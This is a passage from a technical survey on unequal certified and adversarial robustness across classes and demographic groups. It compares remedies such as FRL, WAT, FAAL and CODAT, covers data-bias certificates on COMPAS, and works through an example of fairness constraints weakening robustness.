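The baseline's certified accuracy differs by 18.6 points between the digits 0 and 8, and by 21.6 points between trucks and dogs. With about 1,000 test pictures per class, these differences are too large to be due to chance. Zhang and Evans chose these classes as examples, so the gap between the best and worst of the ten classes may be wider. In Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained network, trucks and dogs were 24.1 points apart under attacks with a radius four times as large.

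Similar classes were again the hardest to keep apart. On MNIST, the baseline could not rule out an attack that turns a 4 into a 9 for 10.1% of the 4s, compared with 0.9% of the 0s for an attack that turns a 0 into a 2. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 19.9% for frogs becoming birds and 9.3% for cats becoming airplanes.

It is unclear how much of this inequality certified training caused. Some of the 57.2% certified error on dogs must be ordinary mistakes, but Zhang and Evans give the baseline's clean error on CIFAR-10 only as an average, 31.8%, not for dogs alone. They also don't include an ordinary network of the same design for comparison.

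The proof technique could also account for part of the gap, if it works less well on dogs. Kaulen and colleagues retrained a SABR network at 2/255 and found that 64.1% of the pictures withstood an attack, but a quick verifier certified only 46.3%. If most of the pictures that withstood the attack but weren't certified belonged to two or three classes, the certified gap would be very misleading. Slower verifiers leave far fewer pictures in that group. SABR's inventors had certified 62.8% with the same training settings.

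The last column of the table comes from a different training objective. For each picture, Zhang and Evans minimised:

clean loss + α · ln( 1 + Σ over wrong classes j of Cⱼ · exp(−mⱼ) )

Cⱼ is the cost of mistaking the picture for class j, and mⱼ is the lead over class j that the network can guarantee under attack. To protect dogs, they set the cost to 1 for every mistake on a dog and to 0 for everything else. Certified accuracy on dogs rose by 28.3 points, and average clean error fell from 31.8% to 30.7%. So it is possible to certify dogs at this radius. But with all other costs at zero, the objective has no robustness term for the other nine classes, which probably lost many of their certificates. For smoothing, Xin and colleagues paired their cost-sensitive certificates with training methods that enlarge the certified radius for chosen subgroups of the data.

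### From linear classifiers to deep networks

For a linear classifier with weights w, the strongest ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by exactly ε · Σ|wⱼ|, as in the earlier logistic regression formula. IBP gives the same number because a single layer has no separate paths to cancel. Adversarial training and certified training therefore minimise the same loss and produce the same classifier, so the theorems about bell curves apply to both. In the earlier example with a narrow and a wide class, the certified errors equal the errors under attack.

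For deep networks, the bound is no longer exact, and what follows is inference, not finding.

A loose bound might act like a larger training radius, as it did in the two-neuron network. In the bell-curve example, suppose a loose bound made the classifier train for a radius of 1.5 when the real attacker has a radius of 1. The cut-off would move from 0.24 to 0.68, further into the wide class. The gap in clean error would grow from 17.6 to 25.1 points, and the gap under the real attack would grow from 24.4 to 39.0 points.

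However, IBP training also tightens the bounds, and by the end of training its main effect may be to restrain the weights. This restraint applies to the whole network, so it might harm every class about equally. But in Hu and colleagues' linear classifiers, a similar restraint widened the gap when one class was rarer, so a uniform restraint can affect classes very unequally.

We can roughly guess the size of the gap from average accuracy. Smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with average clean accuracies of about 64% and 47% had gaps of 39.5 and 52 points. If certified training followed the same pattern, a network with 55% clean accuracy, typical at 8/255, would have a clean gap of about 46 points. Developers should be able to check this easily by counting their existing results by class, because a verifier already gives a result for each test picture and every picture has a class label.

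### Certificates against biased training data

Certificates can be very unequal between demographic groups, but the direct evidence for this concerns errors in the training data. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) starts from a bias model, which describes what might be wrong with a dataset. For example, up to 1% of the women in it may have wrongly received a negative label. A person gets a certificate if training on any version of the dataset that fits this description would lead to the same prediction for them.

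With 1,000 women, there are more than 10²³ such versions, so nobody can train a tree on each. Meyer and colleagues instead run the learning algorithm once on intervals, much as IBP runs a network on ranges. Suppose 7 of the 10 training examples in one branch of a tree are positive. If one label may be wrong, the positive share is between 60% and 80%, so the prediction stays positive either way. If two may be wrong, the share is between 50% and 90%, and the method can't certify the prediction because the branch could be tied.

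They applied this to COMPAS, the dataset on criminal defendants, using a tree with a single split. The bias model allowed up to 0.4% of all training labels, about 18, to be wrong. The method certified predictions for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people.

Meyer and colleagues trace this to how well the tree separates the labels in each group. The best split was the same for every group, but it left an impurity of 0.41 for White women and 0.46 for Black people, where 0.5 is an even mix of labels. If both branches were equally mixed, the majority label in each branch would cover about 71% of White women and 64% of Black people. Fewer wrong labels can overturn a smaller majority. Random changes to the dataset also reversed more predictions for Black people than for White people, so the gap is not due only to imprecision in the proof.

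The size of the gap depends heavily on which labels are assumed to be possibly wrong. When only Black people's positive labels could be wrong, about half of each group received certificates at the same 0.4% level. The gaps nearly vanished when only White people's negative labels could be wrong, and Black men had the highest rate. On the Adult Income data, when any label could be wrong, the rate for Black men was only about five points below that of the other groups.

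Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, replaced the interval approximation with an exact method. A linear regression's prediction for a new person is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = Σ zᵢ · yᵢ

yᵢ is the label of person i in the training data, and zᵢ is that label's influence on the new prediction. To find the worst case, the program picks the labels whose errors could move the prediction most. If three labels have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, and any two could be wrong by up to $1,000, the prediction could move by up to $800.

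On census income data, the racial gap in certificates was minimal in Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland, where the numbers of Black and White people were closer. It was large in Oregon and in Wisconsin, where only 2.6% of the people in the data were Black. Meyer and colleagues suggest that better representation leads to more certificates, but five states are a small sample and differ in many other ways.

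Certification rates also depend heavily on the model and the proof. On COMPAS, linear regression's predictions were certified for 85.2% of people with up to 0.5% of labels wrong, while the decision tree's were certified for only 20.6% with up to 0.4% wrong. The finding that no Black people received certificates therefore applies to one kind of tree under one bias model, not to the dataset in general.

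These results do not settle whether certified neural networks treat groups unequally. A certificate against label errors guarantees that a decision wouldn't change if other people's records were corrected, while one against altered inputs guarantees that it wouldn't change if the person's own picture or record were slightly different. Neither guarantee implies the other. Both studies certify models from standard learning algorithms, so they can't show whether training for certificates has a side effect. Their certificates also cover wrong decisions, whereas certified accuracy counts only correct ones.

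Part of the explanation may carry over, because under either threat, people whose predictions are close to being overturned are the hardest to certify. Nanda and colleagues found that faces labelled Black were closer to the decision boundary in ordinary networks, and certified training could widen or narrow that difference. Training for certified individual fairness, as in *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), would not answer the question, because it instead guarantees that similar people receive similar decisions. A direct test would train face classifiers on UTKFace with adversarial and certified training at the same radius, then compare certified accuracy by race within each age bracket.

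## Can the gap be closed, and at what cost?

Researchers can narrow the gap between classes, but no method described here closes it without a large loss of average accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the better methods for adversarially trained networks raise robust accuracy on the worst class by about 8 to 14 percentage points, but most also lower it on the other classes by one to four points. Nearly all the tests compare classes rather than demographic groups. Making a classifier fairer can also make it easier to attack.

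### Adjusting class weights and radii

Xu and colleagues proposed a remedy, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), in the same paper that described the problem. It starts from an adversarially trained network and limits how far any class i may lag behind the average:

clean error of class i − average clean error ≤ τ₁

boundary error of class i − average boundary error ≤ τ₂

In their experiments, both tolerances were 5 or 7 percentage points. Each limit has a multiplier, which starts at zero and acts as an extra training weight for that class and that type of error. The procedure then repeats three steps:

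1. Measure both errors for every class on 300 held-out pictures per class.
2. Adjust each multiplier in proportion to how far the class is over its limit.
3. Train the network further with the new weights.

The extra weights reduced clean errors in the weak classes but did little for their boundary errors. Xu and colleagues investigated this by giving the boundary error of a single class, deer, up to 4.5 times its usual weight. An attacker could then change the network's answer for fewer correctly classified deer, but the network misclassified more deer even without an attack. A likely reason is that the boundary term, taken from TRADES, ignores the correct label, so it does not penalize a network that calls a deer a bird both before and after the attack.

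They therefore also let the perturbation radius used in training differ between classes:

new radius = old radius × exp( α · (boundary error of class i − target) )

If α is 0.05 and a class stays 20 points above its target, its radius grows by 1% per round, from 8/255 to about 12/255 after 40 rounds. Xu and colleagues capped the radius at 16/255. The table gives their error rates on CIFAR-10 under PGD, with tolerances of 5 points for FRL.

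| Training | Average clean error | Worst-class clean error | Worst-class boundary error | Average robust error | Worst-class robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 55.9% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 19.6% | 39.1% | 49.5% | 49.3% | 77.6% |
| FRL, weights only | 16.0% | 22.5% | 54.2% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| FRL, weights and radii | 17.0% | 26.8% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

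Whether FRL raises robustness on weak classes or lowers it on strong ones depends on the baseline. Compared with PGD adversarial training, the full version of FRL improves both average and worst-class robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Compared with TRADES, the source of its robustness term, FRL has a higher average robust error. Its robust accuracy is 8.1 points higher on the worst class but about 4.7 points lower on average over the other nine classes (assuming the same class is worst in both networks).

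Later methods set the weights and radii differently. Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA) trains a network from scratch and keeps adjusting each class's radius and the strength of its robustness term according to how robust the class currently is. DAFA, which Lee and colleagues based on their finding about similar classes, also gives each class its own loss weight and radius. According to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), it chooses them to shift robustness between similar classes. This makes sense because robust networks mainly confuse similar classes.

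### Training for the worst mix of classes

Another approach uses one maximisation to find the most harmful change to each picture and a second to find the most harmful weighting of the classes, then trains the network on the result.

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, aimed to minimise the robust loss of whichever class is currently worst. Training on that class alone would be unstable, so they used the Hedge algorithm, a standard method for repeated games, to set the weights from past performance:

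weight of class k ∝ exp( η × sum of its validation losses so far )

With η = 0.1, a class whose loss has been 0.5 higher than another's for 50 passes through the data gets about 12 times as much weight. With η = 0.01 it gets only 1.3 times as much, and with η = 0.5 it gets more than 200,000 times as much, so nearly all the weight goes to the worst class until its loss improves. The method also treats the average loss over all classes as an eleventh "class", which lets it fall back on ordinary adversarial training.

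The choice of η determines how much average robust accuracy is lost in improving the worst class. For an 18-layer network under AutoAttack, TRADES had a robust accuracy of 48.6% on average and 21.7% on the worst class. With η = 0.05 the figures were 47.1% and 28.1%, and with η = 0.5 they were 44.0% and 31.1%. Using η = 0.05 therefore raised worst-class accuracy by about 6 points and lowered the average by less than 2, while increasing η to 0.5 raised worst-class accuracy by only 3 more points and lowered the average by about another 3.

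*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents FAAL, a method that recalculates the class weights for every batch of training pictures. It finds the weights that produce the highest loss, within a limit on how far they may move from equal. Without the limit, all the weight would go to one class. With ten classes and the limit used for fine-tuning, one class could take roughly half of the total weight.

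FAAL needs no held-out images, and it can repair an existing network in two passes through the data, compared with 80 for FRL. For an 18-layer network, Zhang and colleagues measured about 5 minutes for FAAL and 3.6 hours for FRL. Each FAAL pass takes only 2% longer than a TRADES pass, so computing time is hardly an obstacle.

CODAT, the method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, uses a different measure of distance from equal weights, for which the worst mix has an exact formula. For K equally common classes, it is:

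weight of class k = (1/K) · [ 1 + √η · (loss of class k − average loss) / standard deviation ]

Putting these weights back into the objective gives:

training loss = average loss + √η · standard deviation of the class losses

CODAT amounts to ordinary adversarial training plus a penalty on inequality between the classes. With η = 0.25, a class whose loss is two standard deviations above average gets double weight, and a class two standard deviations below gets none. Ma and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar penalty, on the variance.

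A class even further below average would get a negative weight, and training would then push the network to do worse on it. With ten classes, this is mathematically possible whenever η is above 1/9. This extreme case illustrates a general weakness of penalties on inequality, which is that a network can satisfy them by doing worse on its strong classes.

### Penalising confusions and enlarging margins

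Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, argue against weighting classes by their performance during training. In one of their networks, the least robust class on the training pictures was not the least robust on the test pictures. Fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL made the two rankings of classes agree even less. (FRL takes its weights from held-out pictures, so weighting by the wrong data can't be the whole explanation.)

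Their alternative applies the eigenvalue penalty for smoothed classifiers to mistakes caused by attacks instead of noise. The theory again bounds the worst class's error by a constant times the confusion matrix's largest singular value. In a million random matrices for ten classes, the constant never had to exceed 1.16. But real confusion matrices are not random. If a network made mistakes only on cats and spread them evenly over the other nine classes, the constant would have to be 3, making the bound much looser.

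Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a 34-layer TRADES network for two passes. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy on the worst class rose from 23.2% to 36.3%, and average robust accuracy rose from 52.5% to 53.5%. The other nine classes lost an average of only about 0.4 points. They do not compare this with two further passes of plain TRADES, which might also have changed the average.

The loss in accuracy was larger with a better starting network. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) makes training harder by perturbing the network's parameters as well as its input images, and a TRADES network trained with it began with 56.2% average accuracy and 25.8% on the worst class. The penalty raised the worst class to 37.6% but lowered the average to 54.5%, so the other classes lost about 3 points each on average. FRL did far worse from the same starting network. Its stricter version lowered average accuracy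 by nearly 10 points and raised the worst class by 2.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, changed the margin by which the correct class has to win. Their loss for a picture of class y is:

loss = ln( 1 + Σ over wrong classes j of exp( −(lead over class j) / γ_y ) )

A class with γ = 2 needs twice the lead of a class with γ = 1 to reach the same loss. The method sets a larger γ for classes whose images have more scattered representations inside the network, and a second term pulls the representations of each class closer together. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 61.9% on the hardest third of classes and from 84.5% to 85.9% on the easiest third. All three thirds also improved on ImageNet.

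However, these experiments used ordinary networks and measured clean accuracy, so the method may not transfer to adversarial training. It relies on hard classes being more scattered, but the DAFA study found no apparent link between a class's scatter and its robust accuracy in networks trained with TRADES. The method might therefore give the margin to the wrong classes.

Lee and colleagues showed that adversarial training makes networks memorise hard pictures, and as another remedy they propose keeping those pictures but softening their labels. An easy picture of a cat keeps a label close to 100% cat, while a hard one might get 82% cat and 2% for each of the other nine classes, so the network gains less by memorising it. They designed this to raise overall robustness. It would narrow the gap between classes only if the weak classes contain more of the hard pictures and benefit more from the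 softer labels.

### What the weak classes gain and the others lose

Papers use different networks and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues began the most useful comparison, and Jin and colleagues added their own method to it. It covers 18-layer networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table's last column is calculated from the two before it. For CFA, WAT and FAAL, the table shows the versions based on TRADES.

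| Method | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy | Average of the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.7% | 47.4% | 12.9% | 51.2% |
| TRADES | 82.5% | 49.1% | 20.7% | 52.2% |
| CFA | 80.4% | 50.1% | 26.5% | 52.7% |
| WAT | 80.4% | 46.2% | 30.7% | 47.9% |
| FAAL | 81.6% | 48.5% | 33.6% | 50.1% |
| Confusion-matrix penalty | 82.9% | 49.7% | 34.9% | 51.4% |

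Compared with TRADES, WAT raises accuracy on the worst class by 10 points but lowers it by more than 4 points on each of the other classes. FAAL raises worst-class accuracy more than WAT does and lowers accuracy on the other classes by 2 points. The confusion-matrix penalty raises worst-class accuracy by 14 points and lowers accuracy on the other classes by less than 1 point. CFA doesn't lower the other classes' accuracy under attack, but it helps the worst class least and lowers clean accuracy by 2 points. CFA and FAAL also average the network's parameters over many training steps, which may explain part of their lead over TRADES.

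*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports a separate comparison using the same dataset, attack and radius but a slightly different 18-layer network. The comparison includes Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), which adjusts the attack strength for each class.

| Method | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy | Average of the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
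| TRADES | 82.4% | 49.5% | 24.5% | 52.3% |
| FRL | 83.5% | 46.1% | 26.4% | 48.3% |
| BAT | 86.5% | 44.9% | 21.9% | 47.5% |
| WAT | 80.1% | 46.8% | 30.9% | 48.6% |
| CODAT | 80.6% | 46.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% |

CODAT performed best on the worst class in this comparison, but it reduced performance on the other classes about as much as WAT did. BAT had the highest clean accuracy, including 75.2% on its worst class, but it was less robust than TRADES by every measure in the table. Results that look fair on clean images therefore don't guarantee good performance under attack.

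Small differences in these tables mean little. Chance alone can move a class's accuracy by about three points either way, and training adds more variation. In three papers, an 18-layer network trained with TRADES had a worst-class robust accuracy of 20.7%, 21.7% and 24.5%, a wider range than the differences between the best remedies. The DAFA study tried to allow for this variation by training each network three times and averaging results over the last five passes, because accuracy on a single class fluctuates more than average accuracy does.

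CIFAR-100 has only 100 test pictures per class, and every method's worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack is between 1% and 4%, or one to four correct pictures. The summary scores in some of these papers exaggerate such results. For example, Li and Liu subtract the percentage loss in average accuracy from the percentage gain in worst-class accuracy, so going from one correct picture to two counts as a 100% gain.

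Li and Liu's tests also show how much accuracy would be lost by making classes nearly equal. They tested an 18-layer network with the C&W attack and included Benz and colleagues' scheme, which adjusts the weights after each pass. Compared with TRADES, the scheme cut the standard deviation between CIFAR-10 classes from 16.4 points to 5.2 and raised the worst class from 24.1% to 31.3%. But average robust accuracy fell from 50.4% to 41.6%, so the other nine classes lost more than 10 points each on average. WAT is better for anyone who cares more about the weakest class than about equality, because it raised the worst class further, to 33.3%, though it left a standard deviation of 12.1 points.

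Better networks trained on more data help the worst class more than most remedies do. Jin and colleagues also used the penalty to fine-tune a very large network trained on a million extra pictures made by a diffusion model. Before the penalty, the network's robust accuracy was 63.3% on average and 35.1% on the worst class, about the same as the best remedy achieved in the small network. The penalty raised worst-class accuracy to 39.3%, the highest against ℓ∞ attacks in any of these comparisons, and lowered the average to 62.7%. The worst class was still more than 23 points below average.

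### From classes to demographic groups

All these remedies need labels for the categories they are meant to equalise. Every training picture already has a class label, but to equalise robustness between races or sexes, developers would need to know the race or sex of everyone in the training data.

With such labels, the formulas behind FRL, WAT, FAAL and CODAT would work for groups unchanged. FAAL builds on group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020 because ordinarily trained models can perform poorly on minority groups. But the weights would often be unreliable because a batch contains so few examples from a small group. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 pictures contains about 13 from each class, while a group that makes up 1% of a dataset would average about one. The confusion-matrix penalty would need a larger change, since an age classifier doesn't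 predict race and so can't confuse one race with another. A developer could build a separate matrix of age mistakes for each race.

The experiments with these five methods use images of objects and digits, from datasets such as CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. The closest tests on people are those of FARMUR, which gives extra training to the less robust races, and of Rivas and Frank's fairness budget, which they tested on income data.

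Narrowing the gap between classes could still help groups that have more members in the harder classes, but not a group for which the model does worse within every class. Reducing accuracy on strong categories is also harder to defend when the categories are groups of people. Few people would object if a classifier became slightly easier to fool on images of ships so that it became harder to fool on images of cats, but more would object if a face recognition system protected one ethnic group less well in order to match another.

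### When fairness makes a model easier to attack

The remedies above try to equalise robustness. Equalising only clean accuracy between groups can weaken robustness. *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* links this problem to how far each group's members lie from the decision boundary. Requiring a model to treat groups equally can move the boundary so that more people lie close to it.

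In a small example of how this happens, a classifier assigns people to one of two equally common classes with a single cut-off. In the majority group, which is 90% of the population, the classes are bell curves with means of −2 and +2. In the minority, both curves are shifted right by 1, to means of −1 and +3. All standard deviations are 1, and an attacker can move anyone by up to 1. The most accurate cut-off is about 0.11, close to the ideal position for the majority. The cut-off that gives both groups the same error is 0.5.

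| Cut-off | Clean error, majority | Clean error, minority | Error under attack, majority | Error under attack, minority | Error under attack, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (0.11) | 2.3% | 6.8% | 16.0% | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| Equal errors (0.5) | 3.7% | 3.7% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% |

Equalising the groups raises the average clean error by 0.9 points and the average error under attack by 1.9. The increase is larger under attack because the new cut-off lies closer to the majority's positive class, where the attacker can reach many more people. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would see less than half of this increase. The loss of robustness falls entirely on the majority, since the minority is classified more accurately both with and without an attack.

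The conflict arises because both groups share one boundary. A cut-off of 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority would lower every error rate in the table, to 2.3% on clean data and 15.9% under attack for both groups. A flexible network may be able to learn something similar if other features indicate which pattern applies to a person. But it would then treat people differently according to their group or features that stand in for it, which would violate other definitions of fairness.

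A bounded loss function, which stops growing once an answer is wrong enough, may also reduce the conflict. With the usual loss, a few people whom the model gets badly wrong strongly influence training, and extra weight on their group multiplies that influence. This can pull the decision boundary close to many other people. Limiting that influence keeps the boundary further away, but it also leaves some of the people the fairness requirement was meant to help misclassified.

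Xu and colleagues' results on SVHN show a similar tension between classes. The version of FRL that changes only the weights reduced the worst class's clean error from 19.8% to 13.3%, but the highest boundary error of any class rose from 53.9% to 56.4%. Some of that rise is to be expected, because a misclassified picture doesn't count towards the boundary error, and once the network gets it right, it often does so by a narrow margin. The total robust error still fell, from 73.7% to 69.7% for the worst class and slightly on average. In the example with the two groups, by contrast, the total error under attack rises.
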